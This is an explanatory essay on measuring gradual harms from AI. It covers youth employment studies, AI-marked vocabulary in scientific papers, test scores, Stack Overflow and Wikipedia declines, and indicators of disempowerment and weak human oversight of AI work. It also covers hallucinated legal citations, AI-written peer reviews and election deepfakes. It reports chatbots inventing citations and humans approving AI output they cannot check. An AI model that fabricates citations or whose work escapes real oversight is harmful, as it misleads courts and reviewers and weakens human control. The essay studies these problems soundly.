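Suppose a country has 100,000 young insurance clerks and 100,000 young cooks when chatbots arrive. Three years later it has 90,000 clerks and 105,000 cooks. If the number of clerks would otherwise have grown as fast as the number of cooks, chatbots have reduced it by 15,000. Economists call this calculation *difference-in-differences*, because it subtracts one group's change from the other's. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changes both groups equally.

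The estimate depends on the assumption that, without chatbots, employment of clerks and cooks would have followed the same trend. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two trends matched before chatbots arrived. If the number of clerks had already been falling relative to the number of cooks for ten years, a further fall would be unsurprising even without chatbots.

Researchers can also look for a dose-response pattern, in which more exposure to the cause goes with a larger effect. If AI can do less of an accountant's work than of a clerk's, accountants should have lost fewer jobs. Another check is to look at an outcome that AI should not affect. If insurance companies also cut cleaning jobs, which no chatbot can do, the insurance business is probably in trouble. A trend that passes all these checks could still have another cause, but that cause would have to affect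 the same jobs at the same time.

### The 19% gap among young Americans

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which handles wages for other firms. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, which is an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do, whether or not anyone in the job uses one.

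Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed occupation groups fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10%. If the exposed groups had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022. They had 89, which is 19% fewer. The 19% therefore measures the gap between actual employment and what it would have been at that rate, not the share of young workers who lost a job. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, and employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4% among workers of all ages.

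The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because more of them left or were dismissed. That makes it a good candidate for a gradual harm, because a graduate can't point to a job that a company decided not to advertise.

Some of the checks support AI as the cause. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and a slump in the occupation would normally have affected them too. Employment of young workers fell mainly in jobs where people had Claude do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mostly used Claude to help with their own work. The fall was steepest in the states where people used Claude most.

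The dose-response pattern across the five groups is uneven. Compared with the least exposed group, employment of young workers grew about 4 percentage points more in the second group, 1 point less in the third, 15 points less in the fourth and 18 points less in the fifth. Most of the drop is between the third and fourth groups. This may mean that AI affects young workers' employment only above a certain level of exposure, or that the top two groups, which contain much of the country's office work, share some other problem.

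### Before ChatGPT

The jobs most and least exposed to AI had already diverged before ChatGPT. The most exposed jobs did much better during the pandemic, because office staff could work from home while restaurants closed. By mid-2020, their position relative to the least exposed jobs was about 13 points above its 2018–19 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points, of which about 13 reversed the pandemic gain.

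Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the boom had already reversed by November 2022. If exposed jobs had only been returning to normal, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years. This is a good argument against the claim that the whole decline was a return to normal, but it is less convincing against other causes that began before ChatGPT and continued afterward. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year.

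### Interest rates, over-hiring and working from home

Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version of the study came out in August 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which had begun to rise in March 2022. Others thought technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and were cutting back.

The over-hiring explanation is the easiest to test, because researchers can leave out the companies that over-hired. The gap hardly changed when computer occupations were excluded and was only slightly smaller when technology firms were.

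For interest rates, the researchers compared occupations that had been about equally sensitive to past rate rises. The jobs most sensitive to interest rates turned out to be ones like construction, which AI hardly affects, so rates explain little of the gap. The measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020, though, and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. They made similar comparisons for working from home and for education:

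| What the researchers held constant | Young employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Education makes the biggest difference, and its role is hard to interpret. AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so it may be hurting young graduates because of what they studied. In that case, holding education constant hides part of AI's effect. But if graduates were struggling for another reason, such as worse schooling during the pandemic, the 18-point figure overstates AI's effect. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates is also hard, because no occupation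 in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates.

Researchers still disagree about the role of working from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that it is too early to blame AI, since the jobs most exposed to AI are often ones people can do from home, and a company whose experienced staff are at home may find it harder to train a beginner. Accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link with AI in that paper's data, which come from online professional profiles and job advertisements, but not in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found a link, so the disagreement probably comes from the data.

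A general hiring freeze is harder to rule out. When companies stop recruiting but keep their staff, young people suffer most because they are the ones looking for a first job. The lack of a gap among experienced workers is therefore weaker evidence for AI than it first appears. But a general freeze doesn't easily explain why young people fared so much worse in jobs exposed to AI than in others.

### Is the gap as large in the whole country?

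ADP's customers are larger than the average American firm. Between 2022 and 2024, employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed jobs by 13 points in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in the national American Community Survey. The interval for the survey estimate, from about −6 to +1, includes zero.

The two sources agree closely about professional, information and financial services (−23 and −21 points). They disagree mainly about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs gaining young workers. Some of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers. Young people may also have found similar jobs at smaller firms that don't use ADP, which would make the 19% figure a poor guide to the whole country.

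Government payroll records are more complete. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, groups jobs by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these groups, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT was released. That supports the direction of the ADP result. But the paper also describes the fall in hiring as immediate, which counts against AI as the cause, because few companies can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. Some may, however, have stopped hiring because they expected to do so.

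### France, Sweden and Canada

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI intensively and other companies.

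Those findings fit together because fewer people were also leaving their jobs. Suppose a company of 100 people normally loses 15 a year and hires 15. If only 10 leave, it needs to hire only 10. Hiring falls by a third while the company stays the same size, and five young people who would have got a job there don't. AI may be one reason the company doesn't grow, but fewer departures could explain the fall in hiring without AI. The remote-work problem arises in France too. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs, and notes that the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate.

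Sweden has records of every employment relationship, which avoids the doubt about ADP's customers. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to study hiring by age. According to Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026), the overall fall in job advertisements mainly reflects a weaker economy, but employment of younger people in exposed jobs has weakened while that of older people has risen.

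By contrast, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), from Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. A later Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI as well.

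A fall in jobs with little exposure to AI shows that something else is hurting young Canadians, but AI could still be contributing. If hiring fell by 20% in those jobs and by 25% in exposed ones, AI could account for the other 5 percentage points. The Bank of Canada did find that people in highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work than others, but it dates the change from after 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

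Canadian youth unemployment also fell from 14.6% in September 2025 to 12.6% in July 2026, according to the Business Data Lab (2026). AI improved a great deal over those months, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of the Canadian figures.

Together, these studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people for some office jobs, at least in the United States and Sweden. The size of the effect is very uncertain. It is also too early to know whether the effect will last, since young people can train for other work and companies may create new kinds of junior job. If neither happens, the greater harm may come in the 2030s, when companies look for experienced staff and find they trained too few.

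### Counting words that suddenly became common

AI's effect on scientific writing is much clearer. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) counted the words in 14 million abstracts of biomedical papers published since 2010. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths in the pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. For each word, they extended its trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would use it in 2024, then compared the prediction with the actual figure.

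"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" was already common, but the share of abstracts containing it was 4.5 percentage points higher than the trend predicted. AI presumably added the word to those extra abstracts, so at least 4.5% of all abstracts were written or edited with a chatbot. Combining many such words raised the minimum to about 11%.

New words often come into fashion, so the researchers ran the same test on earlier years. The test found up to 189 excess words a year during the pandemic and 382 in the first half of 2024. Nearly all the pandemic words described the subject of the research, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while nearly all the 2024 words were matters of style, and two-thirds of those style words were verbs. A new disease or discovery would not explain why thousands of scientists in unrelated fields began using words like "underscore"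 in the same year.

### From a minimum to an estimate

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) improved the calculation and applied it to nearly 1.2 million full papers. The word "these" would have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 if its trend from before ChatGPT had continued, but it appeared in 50%. From that difference, the simple method would put the minimum use of AI at 17% of abstracts.

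But AI can add "these" only to an abstract that would not have had it anyway. Out of 100 abstracts, 33 would have contained it and 67 would not. AI added it to 17 of those 67, or about 25%. It presumably also worked on a similar share of the other 33, where its effect is invisible. In general:

share of texts that used AI ≥ (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

The result is still a minimum, because AI doesn't put "these" into everything it edits. The researchers therefore counted papers containing at least one of a large set of marker words. Almost every paper that has been through AI will contain one of them, so the minimum gets close to the true share. They tested the method on simulated papers, and it came within 2 percentage points of the right answer. Its estimates for real papers have risen quickly:

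| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

A full paper counts toward the 89% if AI worked on any part of it, even if a scientist only had a chatbot tidy a few paragraphs. In passages of equal length, signs of AI were about twice as common in discussions of results (68%) as in descriptions of methods (32%).

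The estimate depends heavily on the prediction of what people would have written without AI. Suppose the trend predicts that 90% of papers would contain a marker word, and 99% do. The formula gives 0.09 ÷ 0.10, or 90%. If scientists have picked up some of these words from reading AI text, and 95% of papers would contain one without AI's direct help, the answer falls to 80%. Other scientists now avoid "delve" because it looks like AI, which lowers the estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which habit is stronger, and the prediction gets less reliable every year.

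Other methods give lower figures. One, which counts marker words per 1,000 words, put the share of full papers written with AI help at 57% in 2025. Two studies that compared papers with AI-generated text estimated 18% and 35% for computer-science abstracts in early 2024. Their results differ because they used different models and instructions to generate the text. However, over 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used AI to help with writing, which makes the higher estimates believable.

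### Why this is not yet a harm

We know that scientific writing has changed and that AI caused the change. The evidence for this is far stronger than the evidence that AI has affected young workers' jobs, because the change in writing was abrupt, involved hundreds of words and has no other plausible explanation. But counting words typical of AI writing doesn't measure whether the papers are any worse.

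Much of the change may be an improvement. In 2025 the estimated share of papers with signs of AI was 85% for South Korea and 82% for China, compared with 28% for Britain. A Korean biologist who once paid a translator, or had a good paper rejected for its English, can now use AI to write fluent English. To find a harm, researchers would have to compare similar papers written with and without AI on things readers care about, such as errors, invented references or results that other laboratories can't repeat.

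The change could also harm authors, since people often discover gaps in an argument while writing it down. Counting words in the finished paper can't show whether its author still thought the argument through, because a scientist who wrote a careful draft and asked AI to correct the grammar may leave the same traces as one who asked it to write the whole discussion section.

### Are texts and ideas becoming more alike?

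Wording seems to be converging. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of a fixed set of marker words, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%. Part of that convergence is arithmetic, because neither figure can pass 100% and the gap had to shrink as both approached it. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) indicates that the trend isn't confined to English.

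Similar words can still express different ideas. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) used a program to sort health informatics papers by whether AI had helped write them. The AI-assisted papers covered a narrower range of topics than the others and were closer to one another in meaning. They also drew on a wider range of earlier research, came from more parts of the world and had about as much impact. Scientists chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the range of topics may have been narrower because people working on fashionable topics were keener to use it.

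Experiments avoid that problem. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, and gave some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. No writer could have noticed this from her own story. The experiment was small and artificial, but it shows how AI could reduce variety while every user is satisfied.

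Science would suffer much more from uniform ideas than from uniform prose. If every laboratory asks a chatbot which experiment to run next, many could run the same one. Researchers could check for this by counting how many different questions scientists in a field study each year. They would need figures from before 2023 for comparison, because scientists have always crowded into fashionable topics.

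### Test scores that were already falling

School tests are a promising way to detect deskilling, because pupils take them without AI and governments have repeated them for decades. Scores are falling in many countries, but most of the decline came too early for chatbots to have caused it.

PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, is the best-known example. Between 2018 and 2022, the average score in rich countries fell by about 15 points in maths and 10 in reading, on a scale where most countries score between 400 and 550. In most countries, pupils took the 2022 test months before ChatGPT was released. School closures probably explain some of the fall, but Finland's scores had been declining since 2006. The 2025 round was the first since ChatGPT's release, and one round isn't enough to separate the effects of chatbots from those of the pandemic, phones and other influences.

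Adults show a similar pattern in PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills. Literacy rose significantly in only two countries, Finland and Denmark, between the first round of the survey in the early 2010s and the second in 2022–23. In the United States it fell from 271 points in 2017 to 258. Interviewers did most of the second round within months of ChatGPT's release, when few people can have used it long enough for their reading to get worse.

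The American school test, NAEP, has results from both sides of the release. The average reading scores of 13- and 14-year-olds (eighth grade) were:

| 2013 | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 268 | 265 | 267 | 263 | 260 | 258 |

The 2-point drop between the last two scores mostly continues an earlier decline, so it is not enough reason to blame chatbots. A straight line through the scores from 2013 to 2022 falls by about 0.8 points a year and predicts 259 for 2024. The actual score was 1 point lower, which is well within the usual variation.

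### What a break in trend would look like

A score counts as a break only if it falls further below the old trend than chance would explain. The five NAEP scores up to 2022 typically lie a point or two from the trend line, and a line fitted to so few points is itself uncertain. Allowing for both, the 95% range for 2024 is about 252 to 266. Convincing evidence of a break would have required a 2024 score below 252, a drop of more than 8 points in two years. For 2026 the threshold is about 249.

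National test scores can rule out a catastrophe, but a serious harm from chatbots could easily be too small to detect in them yet. In the Turkish school experiment, practising with an open chatbot lowered exam scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. Individual NAEP reading scores have a standard deviation of roughly 40 points, so an effect of that size on every pupil would lower the average by 8 points. If it affected a quarter of pupils, the average would fall by only 2.

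Comparing pupils by how much they use chatbots is more sensitive. Fourth graders, aged nine and ten, presumably used chatbots much less than teenagers did in 2023, yet their reading scores also fell by 2 points between 2022 and 2024. This is some evidence that chatbots weren't the main cause of the decline. A stronger test would compare schools that gave pupils a chatbot with similar schools that banned it, provided that pupils at the schools with bans didn't all use one at home.

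Even a clear break might reflect less effort rather than less skill, because NAEP and PISA don't count towards pupils' grades.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

AI may also reduce the knowledge that people share publicly. Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, a public website where other programmers answered them and anyone could read the answers later. The site received around 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in about 2014, but only a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead usually gets a quicker answer, but nobody else can find it.

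Activity on Stack Overflow began to decline well before ChatGPT, so the totals alone don't show whether ChatGPT contributed. In a 2024 paper, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The fall was larger for popular programming languages, which chatbots handle best. This dose-response pattern makes the case against AI much stronger here than it is for test scores.

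It is less clear whether the loss is harmful. Users' votes on new posts hardly changed, which suggests that the missing questions were about as useful as the rest. If chatbots had mainly taken over the easy and repetitive questions, the remaining ones should have become better. But the old answers are still online, and chatbots have learned from them, so the trouble would come with new software, which has no old answers. Researchers could check whether public answers about common faults in new tools are taking longer to appear.

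### Fewer readers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has lost readers more slowly. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported that people were viewing about 8% fewer pages than a year earlier. The foundation blamed search engines that answer questions directly, often with Wikipedia's own text, and young people's preference for video.

The foundation almost missed the decline because its figures at first showed unusually high traffic in the spring of 2025, much of it apparently from Brazil. After improving its bot detection, it found that many of these visitors were bots disguised as people. AI companies and others use such bots to collect text, so AI may have inflated the traffic figures that would otherwise have shown its effect.

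Page views also measure harm only indirectly. Someone who reads a search engine's accurate summary of a Wikipedia article loses nothing that day. But Wikipedia depends on readers who correct mistakes and sometimes become regular volunteers. If fewer people visit, the articles could become outdated years later, along with the AI answers that rely on them. The number of active editors and the time they take to correct errors would give an earlier warning of this than page views.

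## Indicators of harm to institutions

Courts, parliaments and scientific journals keep fewer figures on how well they work than Wikipedia, which publishes its page views and edits every month. Their figures are also harder to interpret. A researcher can test 1,000 pupils, but a country has only one parliament and one supreme court, and both may change slowly over decades. Comparison groups are scarce too, because chatbots reached nearly every court and journal at about the same time. People also disagree about what counts as an institution working well. If a court uses AI to halve the wait for a judgment, lawyers may differ on whether that makes it fairer or careless.

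### Why counting AI use is not enough

It is fairly easy to count how much an institution uses AI, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that such counts don't distinguish uses that give people more influence from uses that take it away. Suppose two programmers have AI write all their code. One decides what the program should do, understands how its parts fit together and builds in a week what used to take her a year. The other approves code he can't follow and couldn't change it if the AI refused. Both count as 100% AI use, but only the second has lost control of his work.

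Any attempt to track gradual disempowerment has the same problem, because a ministry that hands its decisions to AI could have the same adoption figures as one that uses AI to improve its own decisions.

### Measuring influence more directly

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests several other kinds of evidence, such as asking people to predict what a system will do. A benefits officer who can't guess which claims the AI will reject probably isn't in charge of it. But prediction is an imperfect measure of control. Most people can predict their tax bill quite well and can't do anything about it, while a good doctor may surprise her patients and still leave the decision to them.

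Another test is to plant mistakes in an AI system's work and see whether the people checking it notice. Airports test luggage screeners this way by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. If reviewers approve nearly everything, including the planted mistakes, their approval is weak evidence that the work is correct. A commenter on the post objects that such tests mostly cover the failures testers expect and miss the incentives that make oversight fail. For example, an officer might notice that the AI has wrongly refused a claim but let the refusal stand because she would be blamed if the claimant turned out to be a fraud. She would pass the test, but the claimant would still not be paid.

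Interviews could reveal that kind of pressure, since the officer can explain why she didn't object. But people can't report being swayed if they didn't notice it, and most participants in the autocomplete experiment didn't notice. Interviews are therefore better at finding people who feel powerless than at showing that everyone else has kept their influence.

Researchers can also measure power formally, by calculating how well someone could achieve many different goals from their present position. Alexander Turner and colleagues developed one such measure for studying AI systems. In a simplified version, each possible outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to a person. With only one outcome available, she gets 0.5 on average. If she can choose the best of three, she averages 0.75, and with nine she averages 0.9. With *n* outcomes, the average is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), so more options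 mean more power.

This calculation assumes that she knows what each option does. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without saying what the buttons do. With nine unlabelled buttons, she can only press one at random, so the result is 0.5 again. Such a measure would also be very hard to apply to a real parliament, because nobody can list all the outcomes the parliament could bring about.

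### Two proposed frameworks

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., AIES 2025) proposes a broader way to track how AI affects society. The index would combine several indicators of how much power different groups, including technology companies, researchers and civil society, have over AI and its effects. For each group, the index would cover where its power comes from, how it uses that power, which matters the power extends to and how strong it is.

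An OECD handbook lists ten steps for building an index of this kind, and the paper concentrates on the first, developing the theory. The researchers recommend choosing the indicators through a process based on the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Some of the experts would come from technology companies, which would give those companies a say in how the index measures their power.

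The index would be suited to testing whether a few companies are gaining power over everyone else. It is less suited to detecting gradual disempowerment, because Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues chose to measure the power of groups of people, not of algorithms. If companies, governments and citizens all handed decisions to AI at the same rate, the gaps in power between them might not change.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025) gives indicators of how well a country could withstand harm from AI. They cover its vulnerability (how exposed it is), its coping capacity (how well it could respond to a shock) and its adaptive capacity (what it is doing to reduce the risk over the longer term). The paper includes a trial of the framework on Australia.

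In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (August 2026), Simons, Saeri and colleagues extended the framework to companies that supply AI agents. They defined 16 indicators, such as whether a company can halt an agent quickly and whether it publishes incident reports. Then they searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, read the results and kept 142 relevant passages. The documents contained the most information on subjects that also help sell products, such as testing agents and controlling what they can access. They contained less on compensating people whom agents harm, or on any obligation to shut agents down in an emergency.

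Simons and colleagues acknowledge that this measures what Microsoft discloses, and that they can't check whether the company does what its documents describe. They also haven't tested whether two people reading the same passages would classify them the same way, or whether companies with better coverage have fewer incidents. Both versions of the framework measure preparation for harm rather than harm itself. A country could be well prepared for a cyberattack and still not notice that its officials had stopped checking the AI's work.

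Neither framework has produced a time series. The power index has no values yet, and the assessments of Australia and Microsoft each cover a single point in time. Simons and colleagues leave the tracking of companies over time to future research.

### Made-up cases in court

Courts have better figures, at least for one kind of mistake. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, now keeps a database of court cases involving such *hallucinations*. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The number of new cases appears to be falling:

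| January–March 2026 | April–June | July–September | October to 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 | 435 | 376 | 117 |

Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. That may be right, but the recent figures are probably incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database contained about 712 cases at the end of 2025. The 2026 cases in the table add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the current total for earlier years. So roughly 230 older cases seem to have been added after 2025 ended, raising the count for those years by about a third. An eventual 23% increase in the July–September figure would bring it up to the current January–March figure and eliminate the decline between those quarters.

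The evidence on whether better models make up fewer citations is also mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of made-up citations did not fall steadily. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

Lawyers may also be making mistakes that are harder to spot. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted using AI on a brief without checking its citations. The corrected version removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of what the cases said. Because the cases were real, checking only that they existed would not have revealed the errors.

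Computers cannot yet reliably count these subtler errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had AI models look for them. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but only about 41% of its flags were correct (calculated from its F1 score of 55.0%, which combines the two shares). A count based on such flags would consist mostly of false alarms, though newer models may do better.

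It is also unclear how much harm the 2,334 cases represent. American courts alone receive tens of millions of cases a year, and Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". Many come from people without a lawyer. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), lists 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed entries, 64% of which involve people or companies representing themselves. Some of these litigants might previously have filed a bad argument without any citations, or not gone to court at all.

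These collections also include only cases in which somebody raised the problem. As with the psychiatric records, a rising count could reflect greater awareness, and the most harmful invented citations may be missing because a judge believed them. A court could find out whether invented citations are becoming more common by picking a few hundred filings at random each year and having a librarian check every citation. It could check filings from 2019 in the same way to get a baseline, since lawyers misdescribed cases long before they had chatbots.

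### AI reviews and invented references in science

Several groups have estimated how much peer reviewers use AI, though peer review has no equivalent of Charlotin's database. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford estimated in 2024 that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at several AI conferences. In November 2025 the detection company Pangram Labs judged that 21% of the roughly 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written. In the ICML trial, 22.5% of reviewers admitted using an LLM against the rules.

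These figures measure shares of different things (text, reviews and reviewers), so their apparent rise may not be a real trend. They also measure AI use, not the quality of reviewing. The better evidence on quality is mixed. AI reviews at ICLR resembled one another, but allowing limited AI use at ICML hardly changed the scores.

Invented references test whether reviewers catch mistakes, much as deliberately planted mistakes would. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 invented references, and finds them more often in fields where scientists use AI more for writing. Many get past reviewers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 invented references in 53 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025, including one paper with 13. NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers that year, so about 1% of them were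 among the 53.

This shows that reviewers miss invented references, but not that they have become less careful. Few reviewers ever looked up every reference, and before chatbots they had less reason to. There is a baseline for other mistakes. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent papers with nine major planted errors to about 600 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ, who caught fewer than three on average. If the study were repeated now, an average of one would be much stronger evidence of decline than any count of AI-written reviews, while an average of five might mean that AI is helping.

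### Deepfakes in elections

Before 2024, many people expected AI to disrupt that year's elections. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the American presidential vote "was supposed to be" the first AI election, and experts warned of a flood of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and fabricated evidence of fraud. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk over the next two years, partly because of AI.

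The Alan Turing Institute in London identified 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 political uses of AI from elections around the world that year. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made many of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

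The good result in 2024 was weak evidence about 2026, because campaigns used far more AI in 2026. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 election cycle, which implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000. Republican-linked groups placed 90% of the ads. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no AI label.

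The safeguards were also poor. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) tested six image generators in the spring and again in October, and found real improvement at only one company. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

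Yet the ads didn't sway voters, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republicans suffered heavy losses, and James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won a Senate seat in Texas.

The results make it hard to believe that deepfakes can reliably win elections for whoever spends the most on them. But nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the ads, so the results don't rule out an effect. Talarico might have won by more without the fakes, or they might have annoyed voters and helped him.

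A small effect on votes would be almost impossible to detect. Suppose that seeing deepfakes shifted 0.5% of voters from one candidate to the other in an evenly divided electorate. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a survey would need about 157,000 people who had seen the fakes and as many who had not, and the two groups would have to be alike in every other way. Yet a shift of that size is enough to decide a close race. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the American presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million.

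Votes may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt things that are real. That could happen without changing any election result, for example if supporters of both parties dismissed true recordings of their own candidates. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians gained support by falsely calling a true story about them misinformation when the story was in writing, but not when there was a video. The researchers collected their data before realistic AI video became common, so the results provide a baseline. If the excuse now works for video too, people have probably lost some trust in it.

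### Democratic backsliding as a precedent

Political scientists have been trying for decades to measure *democratic backsliding*, in which elected governments slowly erode democracy, often through laws that each look acceptable on their own. No instrument can measure how free a country's courts are, so researchers rely heavily on experts. V-Dem, a project based in Sweden, asks several experts on each country the same detailed questions and uses a statistical model to adjust for some experts being stricter than others.

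These ratings make slow changes visible. Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates countries, lowered its score for the United States from 93 to 83 out of 100 between 2013 and 2024. That is less than one point a year, so someone comparing each year only with the one before could easily have thought little was happening.

Past ratings can also help identify early signs of decline. Jarrett Bell and Sam Greenberg, writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review, compared countries that became less free after 2013 with similar countries that did not. Among free countries, low economic opportunity was the best predictor of later decline. Weak rule of law and limited open debate were warning signs in both free and partly free countries. Election scores, which many people would check first, were weak predictors, and in partly free countries they didn't predict decline at all. Bell and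 Greenberg stress that these are correlations. They also compared five factors across fairly few countries, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the most visible part of an institution will weaken first.

Experts read the same alarming news as everyone else, which can bias their ratings of democracy and of harm from AI. In 2024 Andrew Little and Anne Meng examined more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. Defenders of the ratings replied that modern leaders weaken democracy in ways that simple counts miss, such as putting pressure on judges while still holding elections. Both sides could be partly right, as in the similar dispute over whether people's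 morals have declined.

Experts watching events firsthand also disagree. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) describes how people who all want to protect democracy split over whether it is in danger. In 2010 the Turkish government held a referendum on 26 constitutional changes as a single package. Most were popular reforms, but several made it easier to fill the courts with loyal judges. Many supporters of democracy judged each change separately and voted yes, because the good ones seemed to outweigh the bad. Others saw the package as part of a pattern and feared that the damage would be permanent.

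Such disagreements can last a long time. Somer and McCoy write that Venezuela's opposition parties did not unite until 2015, about 15 years after the decline began. Raising the alarm early can also do harm, since people may stop voting if they believe democracy is already lost. But waiting is risky because recovery seems to be uncommon. Of 25 countries that have backslid since 1990, only four have returned to their original level of democracy, and only one of those has stayed there for more than five years. With so few countries, the estimate is very rough. Even if they were a random sample, the confidence interval for the share that recover would run from about 5% to 36%.

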